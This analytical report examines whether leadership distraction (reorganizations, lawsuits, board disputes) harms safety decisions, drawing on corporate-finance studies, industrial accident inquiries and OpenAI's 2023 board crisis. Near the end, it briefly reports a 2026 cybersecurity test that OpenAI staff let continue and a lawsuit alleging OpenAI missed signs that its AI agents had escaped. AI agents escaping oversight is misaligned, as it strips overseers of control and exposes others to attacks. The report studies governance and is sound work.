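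Manconi (2016), summarizing the later version, reported that companies became 29% more likely to make an acquisition when the score rose by one standard deviation. These deals were worse than usual, and the buyers' shares did poorly over the next three years. CEOs were also more likely to receive shares or options on suspiciously favorable dates. The score is a guess about where investors' attention was, but investors did ask fewer questions on earnings calls when it was high.

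Renjie and Verwijmeren used a similar method to study directors in *Director Attention and Firm Value*. Directors went to fewer of a company's meetings when there was upheaval in an unrelated industry where they held another board seat. Management then tended to become inactive instead of buying other companies, and the company lost value.

The default rule may explain the difference. A company can often make an acquisition unless its shareholders object, but a large acquisition normally needs the board's approval. Distracted shareholders would therefore let acquisitions go ahead, while distracted directors would delay them. If so, the result for directors supports the slowdown claim. But it could also mean that managers work less when directors are not watching, in which case the lost work is unrelated to approvals.

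In the study by Kempf and colleagues, managers who were not themselves distracted used other people's distraction to do what they already wanted. The crowding-out claim and the priorities explanation can therefore both be right about the same decision. At an AI company, a distracted board would do the most harm if the executives wanted to release a model sooner than an attentive board would allow.

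### Studies that measure safety

Sullivan (2010), in *Competition and Beyond*, studied how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) made safety rules in response to accidents and incidents between 1983 and 2000. When the FAA was deciding which rules to propose, a run of accidents with human causes drew its attention away from faults in aircraft, and the reverse also happened. An AI company that has just had a hacking incident may similarly pay more attention to hacking and less to biological weapons.

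New problems made the FAA 4.4% more likely to finalize rules it had already proposed, according to a summary by HKUST (2011), Sullivan's university. A rule's importance had no significant connection to whether the agency finished it, but simpler rules were more likely to be finished. If AI companies respond in the same way, the number of safety reviews they complete in a busy month is a poor guide to whether those reviews dealt with the worst dangers.

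The FAA was already slow-moving. GAO's *Aviation Rulemaking* (2001), a review by Congress's audit agency, cites 40 years of reports about problems that delayed the FAA's rules. The problems Sullivan studied were also all safety problems, so her results show how safety problems compete with each other for attention, but not how a lawsuit competes with them.

Profit targets compete with safety more directly. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) combined companies' accounts with injury records from the US workplace safety regulator. The sample covered 868 companies and had 35,350 observations, each for one workplace in one year (Caskey and Ozel, reposted by MEC&F Expert Engineers, 2017). Injury rates were about 12% higher at companies that met or just beat analysts' profit forecasts than at other companies (Caskey and Ozel, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). With controls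 for other factors, the difference was 5% to 15%.

Companies that only just hit a target have often strained to do so. Among these companies, injuries were more common where the company had deliberately cut discretionary spending, which can include safety training, and where output per worker was higher. The link was weaker where injuries cost the company more, for example in states where compensation claims are expensive, or at companies that could lose large government contracts over a poor safety record. This fits the priorities explanation, because leaders who were simply too busy to think about safety would respond less to what an injury costs.

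This evidence is not conclusive, however. Caskey and Ozel themselves describe managers as "overlooking" safety, and a higher cost might work by drawing managers' attention to it. Their study also had no outside event comparable to a death or an illness, and companies that narrowly beat their forecasts may differ from others in ways that also cause injuries.

Analysts can protect workers as well as put pressure on them. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* (2021) reports fewer injuries at companies that more analysts follow, especially where internal governance is weak. Managers at these companies were also more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls. Outside scrutiny may partly make up for a weak board, but analysts who follow a company's profits are unlikely to ask whether an AI model hides its reasoning.

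Zhang's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Essays on Corporate Social Responsibility*, comes closest to testing whether distraction itself harms safety. It linked distracted shareholders to higher injury rates, again especially where governance was weak. Shareholders do not run safety programs, so the most likely explanation is that managers cut corners when they expect fewer questions. The thesis also found better workplace safety under CEOs with broad, transferable skills, partly because they gave employees lighter workloads.

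*Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) found a large and lasting fall in injuries after private equity firms bought listed companies, even though these firms often replace managers and reorganize the business. Compared with similar workplaces, the bought companies had 0.66 to 0.93 fewer injuries a year for every 100 employees. One possible reason is that a private company no longer has to meet analysts' quarterly forecasts. Buyers also choose their targets, so the buyouts may not have caused all of the fall, and an average over several years could hide a brief rise in injuries during the takeover itself. Still, the result is evidence against the view that governance friction generally harms safety.

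RAND's research review *The Role of Leadership and Governance in Occupational Safety and Health* concludes that a CEO's long tenure can improve workplace safety, so stability may have benefits of its own. It also links leaders' focus on short-term results to more injuries, a finding closer to the priorities explanation.

### What carries over to AI companies

The Danish hospital study found larger effects in growing companies and in industries with highly educated employees, and frontier AI companies are extreme on both counts. Losing a chief executive's attention may therefore cost OpenAI or Anthropic more than it cost the average Danish company. The study measured this cost in profits, though, and lower profits are evidence that distracted leaders do their jobs less well, not that they take more risks. A company that skips a safety review might earn more that year, because it releases its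 model sooner.

The results for audit committees are more relevant to safety deliberation. An audit committee consists of part-time directors who read technical evidence prepared by others and look for problems that executives might prefer not to find. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee does much the same work. In S&P 1500 companies with any distracted independent directors, the median share who were distracted was 25%, which would be one person on a committee of four, the size of OpenAI's in November 2025.

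Masulis and Zhang's company-level results exclude companies with more than one class of shares and companies where one director held most of the shares, because independent directors have much less influence there. Alphabet and Meta both have share structures that give their founders extra votes. A distracted director at either company may do less harm than the averages suggest, because an attentive one could not have stopped much.

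AI companies' boards have too few directors for anyone to repeat these studies on them. If distraction raised the share of directors who miss a quarter of their meetings from 2.4% to 3.6%, a researcher would need about 3,200 director-years in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, and a four-member committee provides only four director-years annually.

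A study inside one company would need decisions that happen much more often than releases. OpenAI's checks of serious alerts, which have a 30-minute deadline, might be frequent enough. The company could compare how often staff met the deadline while its leaders were in court with how often they met it in the weeks before and after. Court dates have little to do with how many alerts come in. Musk's trial would be an imperfect test because it was partly about safety. A dispute over a lease or a patent would be better.

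## Accident inquiries in other industries

Unlike the statistical studies, an accident inquiry can trace a single warning through an organization to find out who received it, what else they were dealing with and why they did not act. No public inquiry with the power to demand documents and testimony is known to have done this for a frontier AI company's safety decisions, so the nearest substitutes are inquiries into a refinery, a drilling rig, a space shuttle and a hospital.

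Only some of these inquiries had strong powers. The US Chemical Safety Board can issue subpoenas, and so could the public inquiry into the English hospital, but the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon disaster could not. Its lawyers wrote that this did not meaningfully hinder them, although Halliburton, which supplied the cement for the well, declined to give them its management documents. After the refinery explosion, BP itself set up one of the two investigations described here.

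### Texas City: mergers, managers and initiatives

On March 23, 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower with flammable liquid while starting up a processing unit. At 1:04 p.m. the liquid was 158 feet deep, but the control system showed 7.9 feet. Sixteen minutes later, liquid that had spurted from a vent stack exploded. The explosions and fires killed 15 people and injured 180.

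BP had received warnings for years. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the liquid had risen above the gauge's range in more than three quarters of the tower's startups over the previous five years. The vent system had been involved in eight earlier incidents, and BP had investigated only two of them as safety incidents. From 2002 on, managers also received reports of aging equipment and of harm from budget cuts. BP staff listed "Texas City kills someone" among the key risks for 2005.

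Over the same period, the refinery was reorganized repeatedly. BP merged with Amoco, the refinery's owner, in early 1999 and bought another oil company, ARCO, in 2000. BP went from one North American refinery to five and replaced the two companies' centralized safety systems with a decentralized one. In 2001 it combined Texas City with four chemical plants. For about three years, the refinery's specialists in process safety (preventing leaks, fires and explosions, as opposed to falls or car crashes) worked for a group that served all five sites, and they did not report directly to the head of the refinery. BP then dissolved the combined complex and moved the specialists again.

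A few weeks before the explosion, the refinery's leaders asked outside consultants why safety was so hard to manage there. The consultants replied that they had "never seen an organization with such a history of leadership changes" in so short a time.

Of the inquiries described here, the Safety Board's drew the firmest link between a reorganization and an accident. It concluded that the explosion would have been less likely if BP had reviewed how its changes to personnel, policy and organization would affect safety. BP's rules called for these management-of-change reviews, but its managers mostly held informal discussions instead.

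But BP also failed to review budget cuts and staff reductions. The Safety Board listed those alongside the mergers and did not estimate how much each had contributed. BP's executives had told the refinery to cut its 2005 capital spending by 25%, even though three workers had died there in 2004. Managers had also raised bonuses at the site after those deaths. This evidence fits the priorities explanation at least as well as the crowding-out claim.

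In its chapter on the startup, the board considered distraction in a narrower sense, as a possible cause of what happened that day, and ruled it out in a section headed "Distraction Not a Factor." The mergers and reorganizations, by contrast, had occupied managers over several years.

The second investigation was by the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker panel after its chair, former US secretary of state James Baker. BP formed the panel at the Safety Board's urging. In *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt, Chairman and CEO, U.S. Chemical Safety Board*, the board's chair thanked BP for funding the panel and called its work independent. The panel studied all five of BP's US refineries and came closer to the crowding-out claim than the Safety Board did.

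It found that head office had sent the refineries so many programs that managers spoke of "initiative overload". The programs covered process safety, driving, the environment and selling off parts of the sites. For each one, a refinery had to make plans, do analyses, commit resources and report progress. Head office provided no extra money for this and little guidance on which programs mattered most. Workers at all five refineries complained that the paperwork left them less able to concentrate on safety and operations. Senior executives whom the panel interviewed agreed that the refineries were overloaded.

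Many of these programs were meant to save lives. In 2003, 70% of the deaths among BP's employees and contractors involved driving, so a company-wide driving standard was sensible. At a refinery, though, the standard took time away from preventing explosions.

The Baker panel concluded only that the overload had come "to the possible detriment of process safety". It was instructed not to duplicate the search for the accident's root causes, so it did not investigate whether any program had led someone to miss a warning.

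The panel also found that BP tracked injury rates closely and that executives mistook improvements in them for a sign that the refineries were safe from explosions. Injury rates have little to do with the risk of explosions. Before 2005, refinery managers' performance contracts set targets for injuries and vehicle accidents but none for process safety. More free time would not have corrected this mistake, because the executives believed they were already paying attention to safety.

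According to CNNMoney's *Safety panel slams BP over refinery blast* (2007), the Safety Board blamed "drastic cost-cutting", whereas the panel found no evidence that BP had deliberately skimped on safety. The panel was less reassuring than this suggests, because it said in its report that it lacked enough information to decide the question and had not seen the refineries' detailed budget requests.

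### Five refineries under the same head office

The Baker panel covered five refineries, so its figures allow a rough comparison between sites. All five suffered from initiative overload, but their safety cultures differed greatly. In the table, overtime is a percentage of standard hours, and the third column covers employees whose work involves process safety.

| Refinery | Plant managers in six years | Employees who said the refinery encouraged raising process safety concerns | Operators' overtime, 2002 to mid-2006 |
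|---|---|---|---|
| Cherry Point | No figure given | 95% | 17% |
| Whiting | 4 | 87% | 28% |
| Carson | No figure given | 86% | 24% |
| Texas City | 8 | 72% | 27% |
| Toledo | 5 | 67% | 20% |

Overtime does not match these results well. Whiting's operators worked the most overtime, but its employees gave the second most favorable answers, while Toledo had the least favorable answers and fairly low overtime. Turnover among plant managers matches the results somewhat better. The panel thought this turnover had weakened the safety culture at Texas City, Toledo and Whiting, because each new manager brought different priorities. But Whiting had four managers in six years and still did about as well as Carson.

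The panel suggested that turnover matters less where a site has a strong safety culture or good management systems. Cherry Point had a stable workforce and a committee of 60 volunteers who met for a full day each month to discuss safety. Overload may therefore harm safety most in organizations that were already weak. Five refineries are too few to confirm this, and the survey took place after the explosion, when Texas City was already changing.

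### Deepwater Horizon: a reorganization in the last three weeks

The Deepwater Horizon rig was finishing BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico when the well blew out on April 20, 2010. Eleven people died, and the blowout caused the largest offshore oil spill in US history. BP had reorganized the team in charge of the well at the beginning of that month.

BP's engineers and operations staff on the Macondo well had reported to the same manager until BP split them into two chains of command, which met only at the vice president in charge of drilling for the whole Gulf of Mexico. David Sims, who had led the engineers, became the boss of his former peer John Guide, who ran operations. Gregg Walz, who had not worked on Macondo before March, took over the engineers.

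The *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling states that the reorganization caused "delays and distractions". Sims acknowledged that Walz might have been taking longer than usual to make engineering decisions while learning the job. Guide told BP's investigators that decisions had been easier and faster under the old structure. Shortly before the reorganization, the vice president had asked managers whether uncertainty about it had caused their recent poor performance.

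This supports the slowdown claim for decisions but not for work on the rig, which went ahead before the planners had finished. Between April 12 and April 20, engineers in Houston repeatedly rewrote the crew's instructions for sealing the well so that BP could return to it later. The first draft left out a key safety test, and the final version was sent on the morning of the blowout. In April Walz wrote to Guide that planning was lagging behind operations and that he had to turn this around.

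So the reorganization may have hurt safety by slowing the planning but not the work. Something similar could happen at an AI company if a reorganization delays the people who design safety tests while the release date stays the same. But it is hard to say how much of the lag at Macondo came from the reorganization. On March 2, a month before the reorganization took effect, BP staff had already promised the rig earlier notice of changes, and the vice president was worried about late plans on other rigs too.

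On April 17, three days before the blowout, Guide complained to Sims that last-minute changes had brought the rig's supervisors to their wits' end, and asked, "What is my authority?" Sims replied that he had to leave for dance practice, that they could talk that afternoon, and that he did not think the reorganization had changed anything between engineering and operations. The commission's lawyers saw no reason why BP could not have paused work while planning caught up.

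The test on April 20 was the clearest warning. The crew reduced the pressure inside the well to check whether the cement at the bottom was keeping oil and gas out. The pressure in the drill pipe should have stayed at zero after they released it, but it rose to about 1,400 pounds per square inch. BP's supervisors on the rig accepted a theory from the drilling contractor's staff that the pressure came from heavy fluid pushing on a rubber seal, a so-called bladder effect. Everyone who later spoke to the commission's lawyers about this effect agreed that it does not exist.

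Sims and the vice president, both engineers, were on the rig during the test as part of a visit by senior staff. Nobody asked them about the result. Less than a week later, the vice president read an explanation of the bladder effect and replied with several lines of question marks. He would probably have rejected the explanation on the day of the test if someone had brought it to him.

The people who could have recognized the danger were close by, and there is no sign that they were too busy to answer a question. The failure was in escalation, or passing a warning up to someone with the authority to act on it. BP could not identify any policy that required supervisors to ask for a second opinion about a strange test result. By default, work continued if the people on the rig were satisfied. The same default applied in OpenAI's cybersecurity test of June 2026.

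The reorganization contributed at most indirectly to this failure. It added to general confusion about who was accountable for what, and nobody seemed sure who should have checked that the people running the test were competent. One of the supervisors was a temporary replacement from another rig. The experienced man he replaced had left at a critical moment to take a well-control course required for safety, and BP had skipped its own review of the substitution.

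Bartlit Beck, the law firm of the commission's chief counsel, later drew a stronger connection. Its *Presidential Oil Spill Commission Releases Report from Chief Counsel, Fred Bartlit* states that the reorganization appears to have affected decision-making in the weeks when the team made nearly all of its risky decisions. The timing is suggestive, but those were also the last weeks of a difficult well, when a team would have faced many risky decisions under any structure. The report's summary of its management findings emphasizes last-minute changes, poor instructions and the failure to make sure that saving time did not add risk, and does not mention the reorganization. Sims and Guide had also been in conflict before the reorganization. In March, Sims wrote to Guide that they could not "fight about every decision".

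### Columbia: a launch date and a piece of foam

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on February 1, 2003, as it returned to Earth, and all seven astronauts died. During the launch 16 days earlier, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and damaged the left wing. Engineers noticed the strike on film the next day and tried three times to get better images of the wing, but managers did not pursue the requests.

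The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported in August 2003, examined the pressure on NASA's shuttle managers. NASA had committed to launching a section of the International Space Station by February 19, 2004, while the White House and Congress doubted that the agency could control the station's costs. Managers received a screensaver that counted down to the date. After foam struck another shuttle's booster in October 2002, they kept flying while engineers investigated. During Columbia's flight, the leader of the mission management team worried that treating the foam strike on Columbia as serious could delay later launches.

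The investigators concluded that the date had influenced many decisions before the launch, and that it may have subtly influenced how managers handled both foam strikes. The effect on the foam decisions is uncertain because foam had hit shuttles for years without destroying one, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. They might have dismissed this strike even without a deadline. After Texas City, the Chemical Safety Board cited the case as an example of oversimplification, in which an organization concentrates on a few risks and plays down the evidence of others.

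The launch date was also closer to a commercial deadline than to governance friction, because it gave managers a reason to want the foam to be harmless. The mission management team met only five times during the flight, although NASA's rules called for daily meetings, so its members could have spent more time on the question. The case is better evidence for the priorities explanation than for crowding-out. At an AI company, a promised release date could have the same effect even if the board had no other business that month.

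### Hospitals: a new legal status and a wave of mergers

Of the four disasters, the one at Stafford Hospital in England most resembles OpenAI's restructuring, because its board was also seeking a new legal form. The Mid Staffordshire trust, which ran the hospital for the National Health Service (NHS), wanted to become a foundation trust, which would give it more control over its money. It gained that status in February 2008. Meanwhile, patients on some wards went without water, food or help to reach the toilet.

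The trust had many warnings. Patients and families complained, and figures published in April 2007 showed that more patients were dying there than expected for its mix of cases. The trust's leaders attributed the figures largely to errors in how staff recorded diagnoses. The health regulator began an investigation in March 2008, a month after the trust gained its new status.

In 2013 the lawyer Robert Francis published the findings of his public inquiry into the Mid Staffordshire hospital trust. He concluded that the trust failed partly because it put meeting national waiting-time targets, balancing its budget and gaining foundation status ahead of acceptable care. He was firm that these goals contributed to the failures, but he did not separate their effects.

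They are hard to separate because, to qualify, a trust had to show that its finances were sound. Mid Staffordshire set out to save about £10 million in 2006–07 and cut more than 150 jobs, even though its wards were already short of nurses. The application therefore took up the board's time and also rewarded the cuts that harmed patients. OpenAI's restructuring differed in that its approval came with safety conditions. Whether a change of legal form harms safety probably depends on what the company has to prove to get it and on how much of the leaders' time it takes.

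One hospital study avoids a weakness of the disaster inquiries because it did not start from a disaster. In a 2002 BMJ paper, Naomi Fulop and colleagues studied nine London NHS trusts formed by mergers in the late 1990s. They analyzed documents and management costs for all nine. At four, they also interviewed board members, managers, clinicians and people from outside organizations.

Leaders underestimated how much time and effort a merger would take. According to the interviews, managers lost focus on services, and planned improvements to them fell at least 18 months behind. The savings in management costs were also smaller than expected.

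This is some of the best evidence that a reorganization can take up managers' attention in an organization where no disaster has occurred. It supports the slowdown claim more directly than the crowding-out claim, because the study measured delays to new services, not injuries or deaths. The 18-month figure relies partly on people's memories, and nobody can know how fast the trusts would have moved without merging. Even so, an effect that long would outlast most of the disputes AI companies have been involved in. By the standard of the queue example, the trusts should have had time to hire and delegate, but either they did not or it did not help enough.

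### Reorganizations that improved safety

Until 2010, about 30 London hospitals treated new stroke patients. That year the city concentrated the first days of treatment in eight specialist units, which had scanners and stroke doctors available around the clock. Stephen Morris and colleagues reported in the BMJ in 2014 that the share of patients who died within 90 days of admission fell by 1.1 percentage points more in London than in other English cities, or about 168 fewer deaths over 21 months.

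Greater Manchester reorganized its stroke care at about the same time but sent only some patients to specialist units, and its death rate improved no more than elsewhere. The effect of a reorganization therefore depends heavily on what it changes. London's plan aimed to improve treatment, while the mergers Fulop had studied earlier mostly combined management. An AI company that reorganizes to give safety staff more authority might similarly benefit overall, even if the change occupies its leaders for several months.

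BP's refineries provide weaker evidence of the same kind. Many workers at Whiting told the Baker panel that they were much more comfortable reporting safety problems than they had been before Amoco's merger with BP. Carson and Cherry Point, which BP bought with ARCO, kept their good safety cultures. The panel credited recent initiatives with improving the safety culture at Texas City, which had long been very poor. New initiatives had overloaded the refineries, but they could also help when leaders backed them with money and their own time. However, Texas City's improvement came after 15 deaths, when the whole company was paying attention to safety.

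### Cases chosen because something went wrong

Inquiries start with an accident and work backward, so they can make common events look dangerous. Suppose that 60 of 100 similar companies reorganize in a given year, and that 5% of companies have a serious accident whether they reorganize or not. On average, five companies will have accidents, and inquiries will find a recent reorganization at three of them, even though reorganizing had no effect. To learn whether reorganizing raises the risk, someone would also have to study the 57 companies that reorganized without a serious accident, but inquiries rarely cover those companies.

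The numbers are invented, but large companies do reorganize often. BP's 2010 reorganization covered its whole exploration unit in the Gulf, not just the Macondo team. If the other teams went through the same change without a blowout, the change alone cannot explain the blowout at Macondo. The commission's lawyers limited their findings on management to that well, and wrote that they did not presume to know whether the new structure was better than the old one.

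Knowing the outcome also changes how people read the evidence. Sims said later that he had taken Guide's email of April 17 as passing frustration, and other emails that Guide sent that day support this account, but the email now looks like an alarm that Sims ignored. Managers receive many such complaints, and most are not followed by a disaster. The Baker panel acknowledged this problem when discussing John Browne, BP's chief executive, who was well known for his work on climate change. It wrote that "in hindsight", process safety would probably have been better if he had shown the same commitment to it. That is plausible, but it is a guess about what would have happened.

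Witnesses have their own reasons to emphasize distraction. A manager who says after an accident that a reorganization left him confused also implies that the accident was partly someone else's fault. Documents from before the accident are better evidence because the writers did not know it would happen. The consultants' memo at Texas City and Guide's question about his authority are therefore stronger evidence than what Guide later told BP's investigators about the old structure.

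An inquiry can reduce these problems by examining days when nothing went wrong. The Safety Board did this at Texas City by collecting data on 19 startups of the unit. Overfilling the tower had been routine in the earlier startups, so its causes were not unique to the week of the explosion. An inquiry into an AI company could likewise include the safety reviews of models that caused no trouble.

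## Disputes over control at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman as chief executive on November 17, 2023, and he returned five days later. During those five days, the people who normally made the company's final safety decisions were deciding who would run it. No accident followed, so nobody has traced how the dispute affected safety decisions, whereas the Chemical Safety Board tried to trace the effects of BP's reorganizations. But documents from that week became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and many of the people involved testified under oath.

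As in the accident inquiries, documents from the time are the best evidence. The testimony came about two years or more after the events, and several witnesses had fallen out with Altman or had their own conduct to defend. Anonymous accounts are weaker still. On November 22, 2023, Reuters reported that OpenAI researchers had sent the board a letter warning of a powerful discovery, called Q*, before the firing. Reuters relied on unnamed sources and had not seen the letter, and The Verge soon reported, also from an unnamed source, that the board had never received one. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports that Helen Toner, one of the directors who fired Altman, gave a different reason under oath. She blamed a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and candor, not any single event.

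### A board short of members and information

OpenAI's board had nine members at the start of 2023, and three of them left by the summer. In November, The New York Times reported, citing unnamed people, that the remaining six could not agree on replacements. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, had been thinking about his concerns with Sam Altman's leadership for about a year before the firing, according to Bloomberg Government. He testified that removing Altman had not been feasible until a series of quick departures left a board whose majority was not "obviously friendly with Sam". The departures also left fewer people to oversee the company.

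The directors who remained often did not know what the company was doing. Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from social media, as the Daily Journal reported. She was not surprised, because she was used to a poorly informed board. Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the whole board had voiced "extreme concern" about the launch. (Musk's lawyers represented Zilis at the trial.)

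OpenAI could evidently launch a product without asking the board, so even a director with plenty of free time would not have known about ChatGPT before its launch. That is a different problem from a shortage of attention. Altman may have thought the launch too minor to mention, since OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a research preview and already sold similar models to developers. But in that case he was deciding what the directors would pay attention to, much as Ocasio describes executives doing.

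Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the legal department had excused a new model from review by the deployment safety board, an internal group that checked models before release. Peters (2026) reports in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* that Murati asked Jason Kwon, the company's top lawyer, and found that his account did not match Altman's. She then made sure the model went through review.

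Questions in Sutskever's deposition indicate that the model was GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced 11 days before the firing. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, argued at the trial that Altman had released it without a safety review. If Murati was talking about the same model, her testimony contradicts Molo. Sutskever had included the episode in a memo to the board, but he testified that he did not know whether the review took place. He had relied on what Murati told him.

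If Murati is right, the review took place because a busy executive checked what her boss had told her. Distrust uses up leaders' attention because they spend time verifying what colleagues tell them. In the queue example, leaders can settle 10 issues a week. If verification makes each issue take 25% longer, they can settle only eight, the same as if a lawsuit had taken up a fifth of their time.

OpenAI's leaders were also short of time well before the crisis. In a document dated September 30, 2022, Murati complained to Altman that "constant panic" about projects, people and goals was causing "chaos and churn", and that the company kept changing its priorities. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) quotes the document at length. Murati wrote it two months before ChatGPT came out, so the boardroom dispute cannot explain the overload she describes.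 It more closely resembles the firefighting that Repenning found at manufacturers.

In the fall of 2023 the dispute began to take up directors' time. The three independent directors, Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, talked with Sutskever and asked him for evidence. He sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever testified that he did not send it to Altman because Altman would have found a way to make the discussions "disappear". The directors were also arguing about Toner, who had co-written a paper that praised Anthropic's approach to safety and criticized OpenAI's. Sutskever testified that he and Altman had discussed asking her to leave the board. According to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, Altman also misled another director about whether McCauley wanted Toner removed.

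Nobody has published the board's calendar for those weeks. The directors clearly spent time on the memo and on Toner's paper that they could have spent on the models, but they had also concluded that what they were told about the models was unreliable.

### Five days in November

On November 16, Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever signed the document that fired Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. They announced the decision the next day. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, lost his seat on the board and quit.

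By Saturday the directors were discussing a merger with Anthropic. Sutskever testified that Anthropic was at first excited about the idea (Drew, *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*). He remembered Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, Daniela Amodei, joining a call with the board, and said the talks ended very quickly. The dispute at OpenAI therefore also took up some of the Anthropic leaders' time.

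On Sunday night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, an outsider who co-founded the streaming service Twitch. Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages between that evening and Monday morning, some at around 2:30 a.m. More than 750 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees eventually signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the board resigned. Murati signed first, and Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman, also signed.

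Employees had several reasons to want a quick end to the dispute. The company was arranging for them to sell some of their shares. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about AI safety.

The crisis almost certainly took up nearly all of OpenAI's leaders' time that week, but evidence that any safety decision suffered is much harder to find. None of the reported testimony describes a review that OpenAI postponed, shortened or skipped because of the crisis. GPT-4 Turbo was already out, and no other major model was due.

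OpenAI did release one product during the dispute. On November 21, while Altman was still out of office, it opened ChatGPT's voice feature to all free users. Paying customers had been able to use the feature since September, so the launch raised few new safety questions. One would expect it to go ahead despite the unsettled leadership if the default rule allowed staff to continue with a launch that leaders had already approved.

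The queue example suggests why such a short crisis might leave few traces. If leaders settled nothing for a working week, seven issues would pile up. They could then settle three extra issues a week, so catching up would take a little over two weeks. The danger would have been much greater if the evidence about a model like GPT-6 Astra had arrived on the Saturday.

### The rebuilt board and the first Preparedness Framework

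OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework on December 18, 2023, less than four weeks after Altman's return. It covered hacking, persuasion, models acting autonomously, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI committed not to release any model that still scored High in any category after safeguards, and to stop developing any model that still scored Critical. Four days earlier, the company's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, had published a paper on whether weaker models could supervise stronger ones.

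This counts against the strongest form of the crowding-out claim, in which a leadership crisis stops safety work in general. The framework came out before OpenAI's store for custom chatbots, which slipped from November to January. But specialists wrote the framework, and OpenAI had announced their team in October, before the crisis. Their work shows that safety research can continue without much help from the board, but it is weak evidence about whether directors read the framework carefully or whether it would have come out sooner in a quieter month. The crisis could even have sped up the framework's release, since OpenAI had a reason to reassure the public.

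The framework gave the board the power to reverse leadership's safety decisions. At the time, the board had three voting members: D'Angelo, the technology executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers. Only D'Angelo had served before. The board took on this demanding new task when it had the fewest members, who also had to find new directors. Taylor and Summers also had to oversee an investigation of the firing. The board grew to seven in March 2024, when Altman rejoined. OpenAI announced the Safety and Security Committee in May, two weeks after releasing its next major model, GPT-4o.

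That order of events fits the crowding-out claim, but it also fits the priorities explanation, because three directors could have set up a safety committee in January if they had thought it urgent. The board had lost knowledge as well as time. Campbell testified that she worried because the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the ones they replaced.

Altman may also have become slower to make decisions. Murati testified that after Altman returned, he dragged out some decisions and avoided controversial ones altogether, according to Robertson and colleagues. But she described this as one of several problems with him that had persisted, so the crisis was probably not the main cause. The reported testimony also doesn't include which decisions were late.

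### The restructuring and the lawsuits

OpenAI's leaders spent much of the next two years on its legal form. In December 2024, the company announced plans to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, and it completed the change in October 2025. In between, it dropped a plan to end the nonprofit's control, and the board rejected a $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit from a group led by Musk.

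The approval process took up leaders' time, but some of that time went to safety. In September 2025, while reviewing the plan, the attorneys general of California and Delaware warned OpenAI of "serious concerns" about ChatGPT's safety for children and teenagers, according to AP's *California and Delaware AGs warn OpenAI over ChatGPT safety* (2025). Later that month, Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had discussed these concerns with Altman himself, along with a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT had guided a teenager to suicide.

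So some of the hours that Altman spent with regulators during the restructuring did serve safety, specifically the safety of teenagers. Harm to teenagers is a serious problem, but the Preparedness Framework does not track it. Focusing on it could draw attention away from tests for hacking or weapons, just as accidents with human causes drew the Federal Aviation Administration's attention away from faulty aircraft.

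Musk's lawsuit, filed in 2024, was more purely a distraction in that the trial was not about safety. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to SecurityWeek. Brockman, Taylor and Altman all had to testify. Federal rules allow up to seven hours for a deposition alone, not counting preparation. After three weeks of testimony, the jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, according to Fortune (2026). It did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its original mission.

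OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI, sued to slow OpenAI down, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. Musk denied this. If the lawyers were right, Musk believed the lawsuit could slow OpenAI down, but his belief would not be evidence that it did.

The jury gave its verdict on May 18, 2026. OpenAI's on-call staff let the cybersecurity test continue on June 27, 40 days later, so the timing does not support blaming the trial for that summer's best-known lapse. Altman also did not make the decision himself. The trial might have left a backlog that was still delaying work on monitoring, but no public evidence suggests this.

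California's own lawsuit followed that lapse and the attack on Hugging Face. Bonta's office announced an investigation in September 2026, served a subpoena on September 30 and sued OpenAI and its foundation on November 16, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state is seeking civil penalties and a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices. The suit cannot help explain the attack, which came first, but it could take up leaders' time during later safety decisions.

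In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), California Attorney General Bonta calls the attack the predictable result of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". The Florida Attorney General, who has sued both OpenAI and Altman personally, similarly alleges that they put speed to market ahead of users' safety. Both states blame priorities rather than distraction, but they are also trying to win, and a company that chose growth over safety looks worse in court than one whose managers had too much to read. Bonta's complaint leaves the question partly open, because it alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped, and missing them could result from a lack of attention.

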